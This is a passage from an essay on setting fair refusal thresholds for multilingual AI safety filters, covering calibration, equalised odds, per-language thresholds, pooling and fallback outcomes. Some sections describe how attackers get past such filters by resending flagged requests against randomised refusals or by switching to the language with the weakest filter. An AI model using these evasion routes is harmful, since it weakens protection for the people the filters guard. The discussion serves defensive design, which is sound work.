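Recent work mostly suggests that the conflict is wider. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, shows that under some assumptions about how predictions are distributed, calibration is incompatible with equalizing even one error rate, and gives lower bounds on the gap. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria instead of one combination, and recovers the earlier theorems as the checklist grows.

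*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) addresses the more practical question of how much of each kind of unfairness a system has to accept. Suppose harmless requests score 0.5% on average and harmful ones 50%, in both A and C. The average score is then about 1% in A, which matches the actual share of harmful requests, and 0.55% in C, which is more than five times the actual share. Giving A and C the same averages therefore makes the scores miscalibrated for C. The paper also finds that for models calibrated over all their users, accuracy and fairness are complements, though greater accuracy can worsen one particular kind of unfairness. A provider that improves its filter can therefore expect the conflict to shrink.

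### Making Language A worse

A provider can still achieve equalised odds for A and B. Hardt and colleagues explain that separate thresholds can give two populations the same pair of error rates only at a point where their ROC curves meet. The curves for A and B meet only at the ends, where the filter refuses everything or nothing. Anywhere else, the provider has to add randomness to bring A down to B's curve.

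Suppose the provider keeps B's threshold at 2, which gives a false refusal rate of 6.7% and a leakage rate of 50%. It can match both rates in Language A by refusing a random 58% of the requests that score 2 or more and a random 5.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests in A, false refusals then rise from 2,252 to 6,614 and leaks from 159 to 500, while nothing changes for speakers of B.

Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reducing an inequality by making some people worse off and no one better off. When appointments are limited, taking some away from one group at least frees them for another, but a refusal in Language A frees nothing that the provider could give to speakers of Language B.

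Levelling down can also happen by accident. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared ways of training a classifier to recognise toxic comments. One method, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. It removed the differences in calibration between identity groups, but only by making calibration poor for everybody. The overall calibration error was 11.8%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

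Random refusals also have problems. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* calls randomising a classifier's predictions "an intuitively disturbing procedure". In the example above, a request that scores 2.1 has the same chance of refusal as one that scores 6, while a request that scores 1.9 has less than a tenth of that chance. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) makes this objection to randomised loan decisions, and adds that even when two groups have equal odds on average, members of one may have no way to get the odds of approval available to members of the other.

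Random refusals also let an attacker get past a safety filter by resending a flagged request, since each attempt is a new draw. If each draw has a 58% chance of refusal, the request has a 93% chance of getting through within five attempts, whereas a fixed threshold would refuse the identical text every time. The provider could store the result of the first draw, but the attacker could then change a word to get a new one.

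Hardt and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. They want the burden of meeting the condition to fall on whoever makes the decisions. Under equalised odds, the filter's performance for the worst-served group limits its performance for every group, so the provider has a reason to collect better data on that group and improve the model. If 500 leaks in Language A are intolerable, the provider has to improve the filter in Language B. This works only if someone holds the provider to the rule, and speakers of both languages get a bad filter until the model improves.

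### The case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equal error rates are a poor target even when a provider can achieve them. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, so that people with the same risk get the same treatment. If the costs of both errors are the same for everyone, this policy also minimises the total cost, by the same reasoning as the cost rule.

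The policy produces unequal error rates, though, because an error rate depends on the whole distribution of risk in a group, not only on the risk near the threshold. Suppose the provider refuses requests in A and C at the same probability of harm, 4.3%. The threshold is 2.00 in A and 2.77 in C, where a given score indicates a lower probability of harm. The leakage rates are 16% in A and 41% in C, and the false refusal rates are 2.3% in A and 0.3% in C. The filter distinguishes harmful from benign requests equally well in both languages, and the same standard applies to every request, but anyone who looked only at the error rates might suspect a problem in both.

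The expanded version of the paper by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) gives a medical example in which doctors screen everybody whose risk of diabetes is at least 1.5%. Diabetes is somewhat more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among white Americans (9%), so doctors would test 79% of the Asian Americans who don't have it and 67% of the white Americans who don't. To equalise those rates, they would have to skip some Asian Americans at higher risk and test some white Americans at lower risk, which is bad for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy violates equal false-positive rates for almost every set of risk distributions.

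A false refusal rate can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose speakers of B start asking the model for recipes, which the filter never flags, and this doubles their number of harmless requests. The false refusal rate in B falls from 6.7% to 3.3%, but everyone who was getting refusals before still gets them. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with a hypothetical change in policing that brings more low-risk people before the courts.

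Making a filter less accurate can also lower its false-positive rate. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people into groups with one average score, until Black and white defendants had the same false-positive rate. This lowered the AUC for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, not much better than guessing. Something similar happened unintentionally in Dahir's tests, where Llama-3.1-8B refused no harmless requests in Somali because it was so poor at the language.

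This is a strong objection to requiring only equal false refusal rates, but a weaker one to equalised odds, since blurring one population's scores makes it harder to match both error rates.

### Replies

The argument assumes that the scores accurately estimate risk, and they may not. If a guard model wrongly adds half a point to every score in a language, as in the earlier example, a provider that required equal false refusal rates would end up with the right threshold. Similarly, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) finds that if a bank systematically underestimates one group's creditworthiness, lending rules that equalise outcomes between groups do good in a wider range of cases.

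Biased labels are a harder problem, because they can make calibration and both error rates look fine. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field. It isn't a reason to prefer equal error rates to calibration, or the reverse, because bad labels make both less trustworthy.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a different reply in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how we treat them. She proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups. A difference in this ratio doesn't prove unfairness, but it is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the system is compounding an earlier injustice.

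Her test would miss the problem in Language B. At the shared threshold of 2, A has about 14 false refusals for each leak and B has about 13, so the ratios are almost the same, even though B has three times as many of both errors. The test is good at detecting a threshold that favours one group over another, but B's main problem is that the filter works poorly in that language.

"Equal treatment of equal risk" is also least convincing for B. The policy can only use *estimated* risk, which depends on how well the filter can tell requests apart in each language. A nurse who writes in Language A gets a low score because the filter recognises a medical question. In Language B, the filter may give her question the same middling score as a poisoner's. That score can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the average risk of everyone who gets it, and still be too high for her, as a speaker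 of the language would notice.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this failure themselves. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in poorer areas. They note that inexperienced designers can cause the same problem by leaving out useful information. Sabadin and colleagues' results on romanised Hindi fit that description. Native annotators could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones, so the information was in the text, but the guard models did little better than guessing.

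In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that predictions can be unjust in themselves, whether or not people use them justly. According to MINT Lab, their research group, the paper holds that worse performance for systematically disadvantaged groups can be grounds for moral criticism regardless of its later effects.

The objection to equal error rates seems right about C but incomplete about B. C's error rates differ from A's because fewer of its requests are harmful, and forcing them to match would mean refusing people in C on weaker grounds than people in A. B's error rates differ because the filter is worse there. That is a legitimate complaint, but no threshold can fix it. AUC separates the two cases fairly well because it does not depend on prevalence. It is the same in A and C but lower in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel call it a reasonable, if imperfect,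 measure for the same reason.

A provider may not be able to tell from error rates alone why a filter treats two populations differently. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases that no test based on the scores, the groups and the true outcomes can tell apart. The best score in the first case uses group membership itself as evidence of risk, while the best score in the second uses only a relevant fact that happens to be more common in one group. A filter that treats every request in Language B as riskier could therefore produce the same table of errors as one that reacts to a topic more common in B. To find out which it is, the provider would have to examine what the filter responds to, for example by giving it the same requests in both languages.

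### What multicalibration guarantees

Calibrating each language separately can still leave scores wrong for groups within a language. A score of 5% could be right for Amharic speakers on average, but too high for Amharic-speaking nurses and too low for another group. Surana found this problem in the toxicity classifier after ordinary training. Its overall calibration was nearly perfect, but its calibration error was 2.9 to 13.4 percentage points larger for each identity group. Temperature scaling did not help, because the groups needed different corrections.

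In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stronger condition called multicalibration. The developer starts with a large collection of groups that can overlap, such as Amharic speakers, nurses, Amharic-speaking nurses, and people who type in Latin letters. Scores are multicalibrated if they are calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every one of these groups.

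An algorithm for achieving this finds a group and a score level at which the average prediction is too high or too low, shifts those predictions by the size of the error, and repeats. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, and accuracy cannot improve forever, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the final scores are at least as accurate as the developer's original scores, measured by squared error, so the provider does not have to give up accuracy to get this kind of fairness.

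Multicalibration can change the order of the scores and reduce the overlap between harmful and harmless requests, which recalibrating a whole language cannot do. Suppose half of the requests in Language B with a score of 5% come from nurses, and that 1% of the nurses' requests and 9% of the others are harmful. The score is calibrated for the language as a whole, and a provider with a cost ratio of 20 refuses every request that scores above 4.8%, including all of these. After multicalibration, the nurses' requests score 1% and the others 9%, so the provider answers the nurses. The overlap shrinks because the algorithm uses information that the filter ignored.

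Multicalibration helps only if the developer has included a relevant group and the provider knows who belongs to it. If nothing in the available data distinguishes a nurse's question from a poisoner's, both get the same score. Multicalibration also needs enough examples. If 1% of a group's requests are harmful, 10,000 labelled requests will include only about 100 harmful ones, and the algorithm has to spread these over every score level it checks.

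Researchers have started to use the method with language models. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses it to predict faults such as hallucinations and safety violations from the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its response. If the groups are prompt topics, for example, the predicted risk should be right on average for medical questions as well as for all questions together.

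Multicalibration doesn't correct biased labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address only the discrimination that an algorithm adds while learning from its data. Multicalibration also doesn't equalise error rates, and they explain why with an example about weather. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were well calibrated. But the mayor of A could complain that her two sunny days were just as sunny as B's, yet the forecaster gave them an 80% chance of rain and B's only 20%.

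The forecaster could not know in advance which days would be sunny. Similarly, a filter cannot identify an innocent user whose request looks like many harmful ones from the same population. Even if its score is as accurate as the data allow, that user is still more likely to be refused because of what other people ask.

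## Should each language have its own threshold?

Each language should usually have its own threshold if the provider has enough labelled requests to set one. The same score can mean a different chance of harm in each language, so a single threshold on the raw score holds speakers of some languages to a stricter standard than others. Du and colleagues point out that when a company checks its thresholds only in English, speakers of less-resourced languages get less reliable decisions, with no sign of the drop in reliability.

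A separate threshold does much less for a language such as B, where harmful and harmless requests get similar scores.

### What Language B would gain

The table compares two thresholds for Language B, the one that is best for Language A and the one that is best for B. It totals the errors over 100,000 requests, counting each leak as either 20 or 100 false refusals.

| Cost ratio | Threshold used in B | False refusal rate | Leakage rate | Total cost |
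|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A's (2.03) | 6.3% | 51.3% | 16,460 |
| 20 | B's own (2.32) | 3.5% | 62.4% | 15,910 |
| 100 | A's (1.50) | 15.9% | 30.7% | 46,530 |
| 100 | B's own (1.24) | 22.9% | 22.5% | 45,100 |

Giving Language B its own threshold lowers the total cost by only about 3% at either ratio. A separate threshold helps much more when the filter shifts every score in a language by the same amount. If it added half a point to every score in Language A, correcting that language's threshold would cut the cost at a ratio of 20 by 29%.

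At that ratio, the threshold that minimizes weighted errors lets through 62% of harmful requests in B, compared with 17% in A. The filter is so poor in B that catching each additional harmful request would require more than 20 false refusals. The people with the worst filter therefore also get the least protection, including from scams and abuse in their own language.

A provider that finds this unacceptable can cap the leakage. A cap of 50% requires a threshold of 2, which nearly doubles false refusals, to 6.7%, but raises the total cost by only 4%. Matching A's 17% leakage would mean refusing 30% of harmless requests, which at a cost ratio of 20 would do more harm than switching the filter off. Getting close to A's level of protection therefore requires a better filter.

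### Separate thresholds for African languages

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) trained one small classifier to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages spoken in Africa. The system made a shortlist of plausible topics for each article. If the shortlist had exactly one topic, the system applied that label. Otherwise, it passed the article to a person. The threshold determined how long the shortlists were, and the target was for 90% of them to contain the right topic.

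With one threshold for all languages, the system met the target on average but reached only 77.5% in Somali. When it labelled a Somali article itself, it was right 79.5% of the time. A threshold set on Somali alone raised this to 94.4%, but the share of Somali articles that went to a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%.

A second test, on the sentiment of tweets, included two languages missing from the training data. With the shared threshold, the system still labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets without passing them to a person, and was right about as often as random guessing among three options. With a separate threshold for each language, it passed at least 95% of the tweets in both languages to a person. That is sensible for a system that can't classify them reliably, but a safety filter usually has no person to pass requests to, so it would have to refuse or answer nearly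 all requests in such languages.

### One confidence threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that give a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. The team gave the models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and asked which of 59 options the user wanted, such as setting an alarm or playing music. If the most likely option had a probability of at least 0.9, the system would act on it. Otherwise it would pass the request to a person. The team fixed the sample, the threshold and the main measure in writing before sending any of these requests.

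One request was "hey siri what's the time". OpenAI's model chose the right option in three languages, but the probability it gave that option was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the system would have acted only on the English version.

To separate such cases from plain mistakes, the main measure included only requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. The English versions of these requests passed the threshold more often in all 150 model-language comparisons, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model.

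OpenAI's model acted on 59% of all requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. It was mostly right when it acted, and no model was wrong in more than 8.2% of the decisions it acted on in any language. The unfairness was therefore mainly in who got an automatic answer. A standard calibration check would have missed this in OpenAI's model, because its expected calibration error was 4.0% in English and between 2.2% and 5.7% in the other languages.

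Yao and colleagues then gave each language its own threshold, aiming for 5% of the automatic decisions to be wrong. They set the thresholds on half of the requests, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. All three models still acted on more requests in English than in the average other language, by 17 to 19 percentage points, because confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English. Microsoft's model, for example, acted on 81% of requests in English and 63% in the average other language.

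Translating each request into English first had a large effect at the fixed threshold of 0.9 and a smaller one with separate thresholds:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead at 0.9, requests right in both languages | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| Same, after translation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| English lead with separate thresholds, all requests | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| Same, after translation | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

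Translation seems to remove most of the shift in confidence but only part of the overlap. For OpenAI's model, the improvement with separate thresholds was small enough to be chance. Translation also raised the error rate of the automatic decisions that OpenAI's model made in Swahili, from 5.8% to 7.1%.

The requests in other languages had been translated from English, which could have made them sound unnatural. So the team also used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, with English versions by human translators. The gap was wider, at 25 to 33 points, even though the English versions were now the translations.

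A small classifier trained on all 51 languages had a gap of only 1.8 points. But it was overconfident, and up to 13.9% of its automatic decisions in a single language were wrong. A system that is confident about everything treats languages equally at a threshold because all its decisions pass.

The study concerns what people want from a voice assistant, not whether they intend harm, so the gaps between languages could be larger or smaller for a safety filter. But it tests the same remedy on current commercial models, and the result agrees with the arithmetic for Language B. Separate thresholds can equalise the error rate among automatic decisions, but speakers of some languages will still get worse service.

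### Too few labels

Rare languages have few labelled requests, and especially few harmful ones, so even an error-free test proves little. A filter with error rate p handles n requests without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. A provider that sees no errors in n cases can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports no failures in 500 trials of its method, and notes that the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%.

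A provider would need about 300 harmful requests in Language B, and would have to catch them all, to show that leakage in that language is below 1%. If 1% of requests are harmful, it would have to label about 30,000 random requests to find that many. It would need far fewer harmful requests to discover a serious problem. With 50, it could estimate a leakage rate of 62% to within about 13 points.

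Harmless requests are easier to collect, but a threshold based on a small sample of them can still miss its target by a wide margin. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) used 200 unmarked texts to set a watermark detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then tested it on 800 others. Over 20 random splits, the actual rate averaged 4.8% but ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

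Chance alone would produce about that much variation, because only about ten of the 200 texts score above the threshold, and the threshold's position depends on those few. For a target of 1%, a provider needs 1,000 harmless requests to have ten above the threshold, and the actual rate will typically miss the target by about a third. With 10,000 requests, it will typically miss by about a tenth.

The number of labels a provider needs depends on what it wants to promise. Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 per language, which kept the typical deviation from their 90% target to two or three percentage points. Yao and colleagues asked for 90% confidence that at most 5% of a language's automatic decisions would be wrong. Meeting that standard takes at least 45 decisions above the threshold, even if none of them is wrong. With 300 labels per language, they could certify a threshold in 63% of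 attempts for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. With 150 labels, the figures were 30%, 27% and 2%. Without certification, about half of the thresholds missed the 5% target on new requests, as one would expect of thresholds set right at the limit.

The labeled examples also have to resemble live traffic. When Vangala and Navya set thresholds on one official batch of tweets and tested them on another, reliability in Moroccan Arabic was 80%, compared with 90% when they split the same tweets at random.

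A provider with few labels does not have to choose between a noisy threshold and a borrowed one. It can combine them, which statisticians call partial pooling. *SKILL.nb* (2026), a paper on AI agents' workflows, describes a simple version:

threshold = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × pooled estimate, where w = n/(n + n₀)

Here n is the number of labels in the group, and n₀ is the number at which both estimates get equal weight. Suppose 50 labelled requests in Language B suggest a threshold of 2.6, the pooled threshold is 2.03 and n₀ is 100. The combined threshold is 2.22, which is closer to B's true optimum of 2.32 than either estimate alone. With 900 labels, B's own estimate would get 90% of the weight.

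Pooling helps when a language's own estimate is noisy and its true threshold is close to the pooled one. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives an exact condition for the extreme case of ignoring the group's own data. Ignoring it reduces the expected squared error only if the squared distance between the group's true value and the pooled value is smaller than the variance of the group's own estimate. At a cost ratio of 20, B's best threshold is 0.28 above A's. If the provider knows the prevalence and the shape of the score distributions, about 20 labelled requests of each kind are enough for B's own estimate to beat A's threshold. Real score distributions are less regular, so the number needed is probably higher, but a language with a few hundred labels should rarely have to rely on another language's threshold alone.

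An example from software engineering supports a compromise. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018) modelled a measure of code complexity to set warning levels for different projects, and found partial pooling nearly twice as effective as one global model. Separate estimates did nearly as well as partial pooling, probably because there was plenty of data.

The provider also has to choose which languages to pool. An average over all users mostly reflects English, so it may be a poor guide for Somali. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into clusters and trains a guard model on 13 well-resourced languages from those clusters. A provider could use similar clusters to decide which languages should share labels. Salem and colleagues use a stricter method, which gives each request the threshold of the most specific group with enough labels. They tested it on exam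 questions grouped by subject and difficulty. In the two main tests, the share of questions answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

When harmful examples are almost entirely missing, a provider can build the score from harmless ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that flag requests that look unusual compared with safe text. They sort safe text into clusters and can adjust the scores in each cluster using labels for under 1% of the data. Before this adjustment, the methods had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on six models, compared with at least 0.97 for a detector also trained on harmful examples. The clusters are not languages, and text in a rare language might look unusual only because the language is rare, so the provider would need safe text in every language it serves.

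With a thousand labeled prompts, retraining the filter may work better than changing its threshold. Chu and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 3 on 1,078 Taiwanese prompts, about half of them unsafe. On held-out prompts, leakage fell from 44% to 2% and false positives fell from 2.6% to 1.7%. Changing the threshold alone could not have cut leakage that much without adding false positives. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training data, though, so the gain on live traffic may be smaller.

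### Mixed and misidentified languages

A system with separate thresholds has to identify the language of each request. Vangala and Navya note that language identification is weaker for languages with little data, and many people mix languages within a sentence. Chu and colleagues describe a crude sexual prompt that Llama Guard 3 missed because its key word was Taiwanese Hokkien written in Chinese characters. A language identifier would probably label the whole sentence as Mandarin.

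When the language identifier is unsure, the provider can average the chance of harm across the possible languages, weighted by the identifier's probabilities, instead of picking one language. Suppose the identifier gives a request a 70% chance of being in Language A and a 30% chance of being in Language B. A score of 2 means a 4.3% chance of harm in A and a 3.0% chance in B, so the weighted average is 3.9%. With a cost ratio of 20, the provider refuses at 4.8% or higher, so it answers this request.

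Another solution is to group the labelled requests by the language the identifier assigns them. The threshold for "Somali" then suits all requests the identifier classifies as Somali, including those it misidentifies. Requests that are too short or too mixed to identify can form their own group.

The language of a guard model's instructions may also affect its scores. Mozilla.ai tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* with 30 questions about seeking asylum, each in English and Farsi. Three language models answered the questions, and guard models scored each answer against the same policy in both languages. One guard, Glider, scores from 0 to 4. Its two scores for the same answer differed by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. Another guard, FlowJudge, had differences that large in at most 3.3% of cases. Mozilla.ai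 ran each guard only once, so some of Glider's differences may be random. A provider that translates its policy should still set its thresholds again afterwards.

### Attackers who switch language

An attacker can choose the language with the weakest filter. At a cost ratio of 20, switching from Language A to Language B raises the attacker's chance of success from 17% to 62%. Protection against determined attackers therefore depends on the filter in the weakest language, not on the average over all traffic.

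The language in which a model is most vulnerable need not be a rare one. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found that about a third of the model configurations they tested were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, so each provider has to find out which languages its own models are weakest in.

Switching can also hurt a language's own speakers, who get more false refusals because of harmful requests from people who may not even speak it. Suppose B has a hundredth of A's traffic, and 1% of the harmful requests in A move to B. The number of harmful requests in B doubles, so their prevalence rises from 1% to about 2%. At a cost ratio of 20, B's best threshold then falls from 2.32 to 1.85, and false refusals rise from 3.5% to 8.8%.

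A shared raw threshold would not close the gap, because at A's threshold B would still let through 51% of harmful requests. For the gravest harms, it would be worse than separate thresholds. At a cost ratio of 1,000, A's threshold of 0.73 lets through 1.2% of harmful requests in A but 10% in B. B's own threshold of −0.29 lets through 1.1%, so an attacker gains nothing by switching languages. The danger is greatest when a provider uses a moderate cost ratio for every kind of harm, because B's own threshold is then more lenient than A's.

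For harms such as biological and chemical weapons, the provider should therefore set one limit on leakage and meet it in every language, using whatever raw threshold that requires. In B, this means a threshold of −0.29, which refuses 79% of harmless requests. The provider can reduce these refusals by using a separate classifier that acts only on those subjects. If 1% of harmless requests in B touch on them and the classifier refuses 79% of these, it refuses 0.8% of harmless requests overall. Biologists and doctors would notice these refusals, but most speakers of B would not. For scams, insults and other harms that mostly affect people who share the attacker's language, the provider can still set each language's threshold according to its error costs.

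### Language and national origin

A company that treats languages differently may be treating nationalities or ethnic groups differently, which the law often forbids. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on national-origin discrimination cover linguistic characteristics. In Lau v. Nichols (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco's schools for failing to help Chinese-speaking pupils who could not follow lessons in English. But American courts have not generally equated language with national origin, especially when the person also speaks English.

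The rule closest to this case is in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for tests that measure one group less accurately. It doesn't cover chatbots, but it shows that lawmakers can regard separate thresholds as discrimination even when they are meant to correct a test. Medicine has more freedom. Sweden, for example, uses different bowel-screening cut-offs for women and men.

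A shared threshold also carries a legal risk, because a neutral rule can disadvantage one group. The European Union's Racial Equality Directive bans such rules in the provision of goods and services unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. American law is narrower. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), a case about a driving test that Alabama offered only in English, the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce regulations against unequal effects in federally funded programmes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects.

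A provider accused of discrimination can best reply that it applies one standard, a single probability of harm, and uses language only to convert scores into that probability. It can also base the conversion on the language of each request and ignore the user's name, location and nationality, so that anyone who writes in Somali gets the same treatment. This defence is much stronger if the provider has measured both kinds of error in each language and can show that the conversion makes the scores more accurate. It is weaker if the provider uses different cost ratios for different languages, because its users then face different standards. How courts would apply any of these laws to a refusal filter remains uncertain.

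### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold can stop working when the provider updates the underlying model. Shire and Kim tested this for probes of a model's activations in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026). They trained each probe to recognise harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or its threshold. They ran this test 18 times, using 16 updates of public models.

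The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the original model. The threshold became far too lenient in one test, where one version of Mistral's instruction-tuned model was updated to the next. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

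A provider that monitored only AUC would have missed all of this, because AUC never changed by more than 0.006. The updates moved the scores and changed their spread but left their order almost intact. The same thing would happen in Language A if an update raised the average score of harmless requests from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. At a threshold of 2, the false refusal rate would rise from 2.3% to 10.6%.

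Eight of the ten increases came from a first round of tests, in which nearly all the updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. In a second round, most updates were new releases or later training steps, and only two of the nine doubled the rate. The rounds also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

To correct false refusals after a model update, Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold until it flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests of the first round, this brought the average false-positive rate on other prompts to within 2% of its target, without any new labels. They also tried a simpler check that estimates the new rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. Across 156 tests on different layers of the models, it detected 92%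 of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others. A rule based on AUC detected 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

Separate thresholds multiply this work, since an update could shift the scores by a different amount in each language. A provider with thresholds for 51 languages would need stored harmless requests in all 51. It would also need some harmful requests, because the repair fixes only the false refusal rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%.

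## What can a provider do besides moving the threshold?

Besides answering or refusing a suspicious request, a provider can leave out the dangerous part of the answer, ask the user a question, pass the request to a person or send it to a weaker model. It can also find out more about its users and set a more lenient threshold for some of them, such as verified biologists. These measures can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do.

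### When a third outcome is worth having

In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to decide. A machine that reads characters, for example, can set an unclear one aside for a person. If every misreading carries a penalty of 1 and setting a character aside carries a penalty of t, the machine should set a character aside whenever its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − t.

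A safety filter needs a longer version of the rule, because its two errors have different costs and the middle outcome can also do harm. As before, C_F is the cost of refusing a harmless request and C_L the cost of answering a harmful one. Let the middle outcome cost a if the request is harmless and b if it is harmful. For a request with probability q of being harmful, the expected costs are:

- answer: qC_L
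- middle outcome: (1 − q)a + qb
- refuse: (1 − q)C_F

The middle outcome is better than answering once

q/(1 − q) ≥ a/(C_L − b)

and better than refusing as long as

q/(1 − q) ≤ (C_F − a)/b

The provider therefore has two thresholds. It answers below the lower one, refuses above the upper one and uses the middle outcome in between. There is a gap between the two only if

a/C_F + b/C_L < 1

If an outcome between a refusal and a full answer is half as bad as a refusal for innocent users, it has to prevent more than half of the harm that a full answer would do.

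Suppose a false refusal does 1 unit of harm, a leak does 20, and the provider can also fall back to a weaker model. Fallback does 0.2 units of harm if the user is innocent and 2 units if the request is harmful. Instead of refusing above a single threshold of 4.8%, the provider then falls back above 1.1% and refuses above 28.6%. The table gives the results per 100,000 requests for the two invented languages, using the best thresholds for each.

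| | A, two outcomes | A, three outcomes | B, two outcomes | B, three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, refused | 2,080 | 320 | 3,430 | 70 |
| Harmless, weaker model | – | 5,900 | – | 20,520 |
| Harmful, answered in full | 167 | 71 | 624 | 246 |
| Harmful, weaker model | – | 321 | – | 709 |
| Total cost | 5,420 | 3,560 | 15,910 | 10,510 |

Giving Language B its own threshold cut the cost of its errors by only about 3%. Adding fallback to a weaker model cuts it by another 34%. But about a fifth of harmless requests in B then go to the weaker model, compared with 6% in A, and the benefit shrinks if that model is especially poor in B.

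Reducing the cost of a false positive also lowers the best threshold. Suppose the provider sends every flagged request to the weaker model instead of refusing it, and that model is no use to attackers, so b is 0. The ordinary two-outcome rule then applies, with a in place of C_F. Cutting the cost of a false positive from 1 to 0.2 raises the cost ratio from 20 to 100 and lowers the best threshold in Language A from 2.03 to 1.50. The filter then flags 6.7% of harmless requests instead of 2.1%.

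Innocent users are still better off. They had 2,080 refusals before, and now they have 6,660 fallbacks, each a fifth as harmful as a refusal, which together do as much harm as about 1,330 refusals. A provider that introduces fallback should therefore expect to flag more requests, and a higher flag rate does not mean the service has got worse.

### People, questions and monitoring

Human review is the traditional middle outcome, but there are too many requests for people to review. In the example, 6.2% of requests in Language A fall between the two thresholds. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would have 6.2 million to review. At two minutes each, this would take about 26,000 people working eight-hour days. Narrowing the band to catch a tenth as many requests would still require 2,600. Human review is realistic only for a narrow category of requests or for accounts already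 under suspicion.

The model can ask a clarifying question, which burdens an honest user much less than a refusal does, but an attacker can lie in reply. Suppose a question is a tenth as burdensome to an honest user as a refusal and stops one attacker in five. If the cost ratio between helping an attacker and refusing an honest user is 20, asking is better than either answering or refusing only when the chance of harm is between 2.4% and 5.3%. Some models also accept users' answers easily. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

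A provider can also answer a request and keep monitoring the user. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that the safeguards allow, monitor or block a request depending on its group. With monitoring, honest users lose some privacy but don't wait longer for an answer. Monitoring doesn't stop the first harmful answer, though it may help the provider suspend the account before it receives many more.

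### Safe completion

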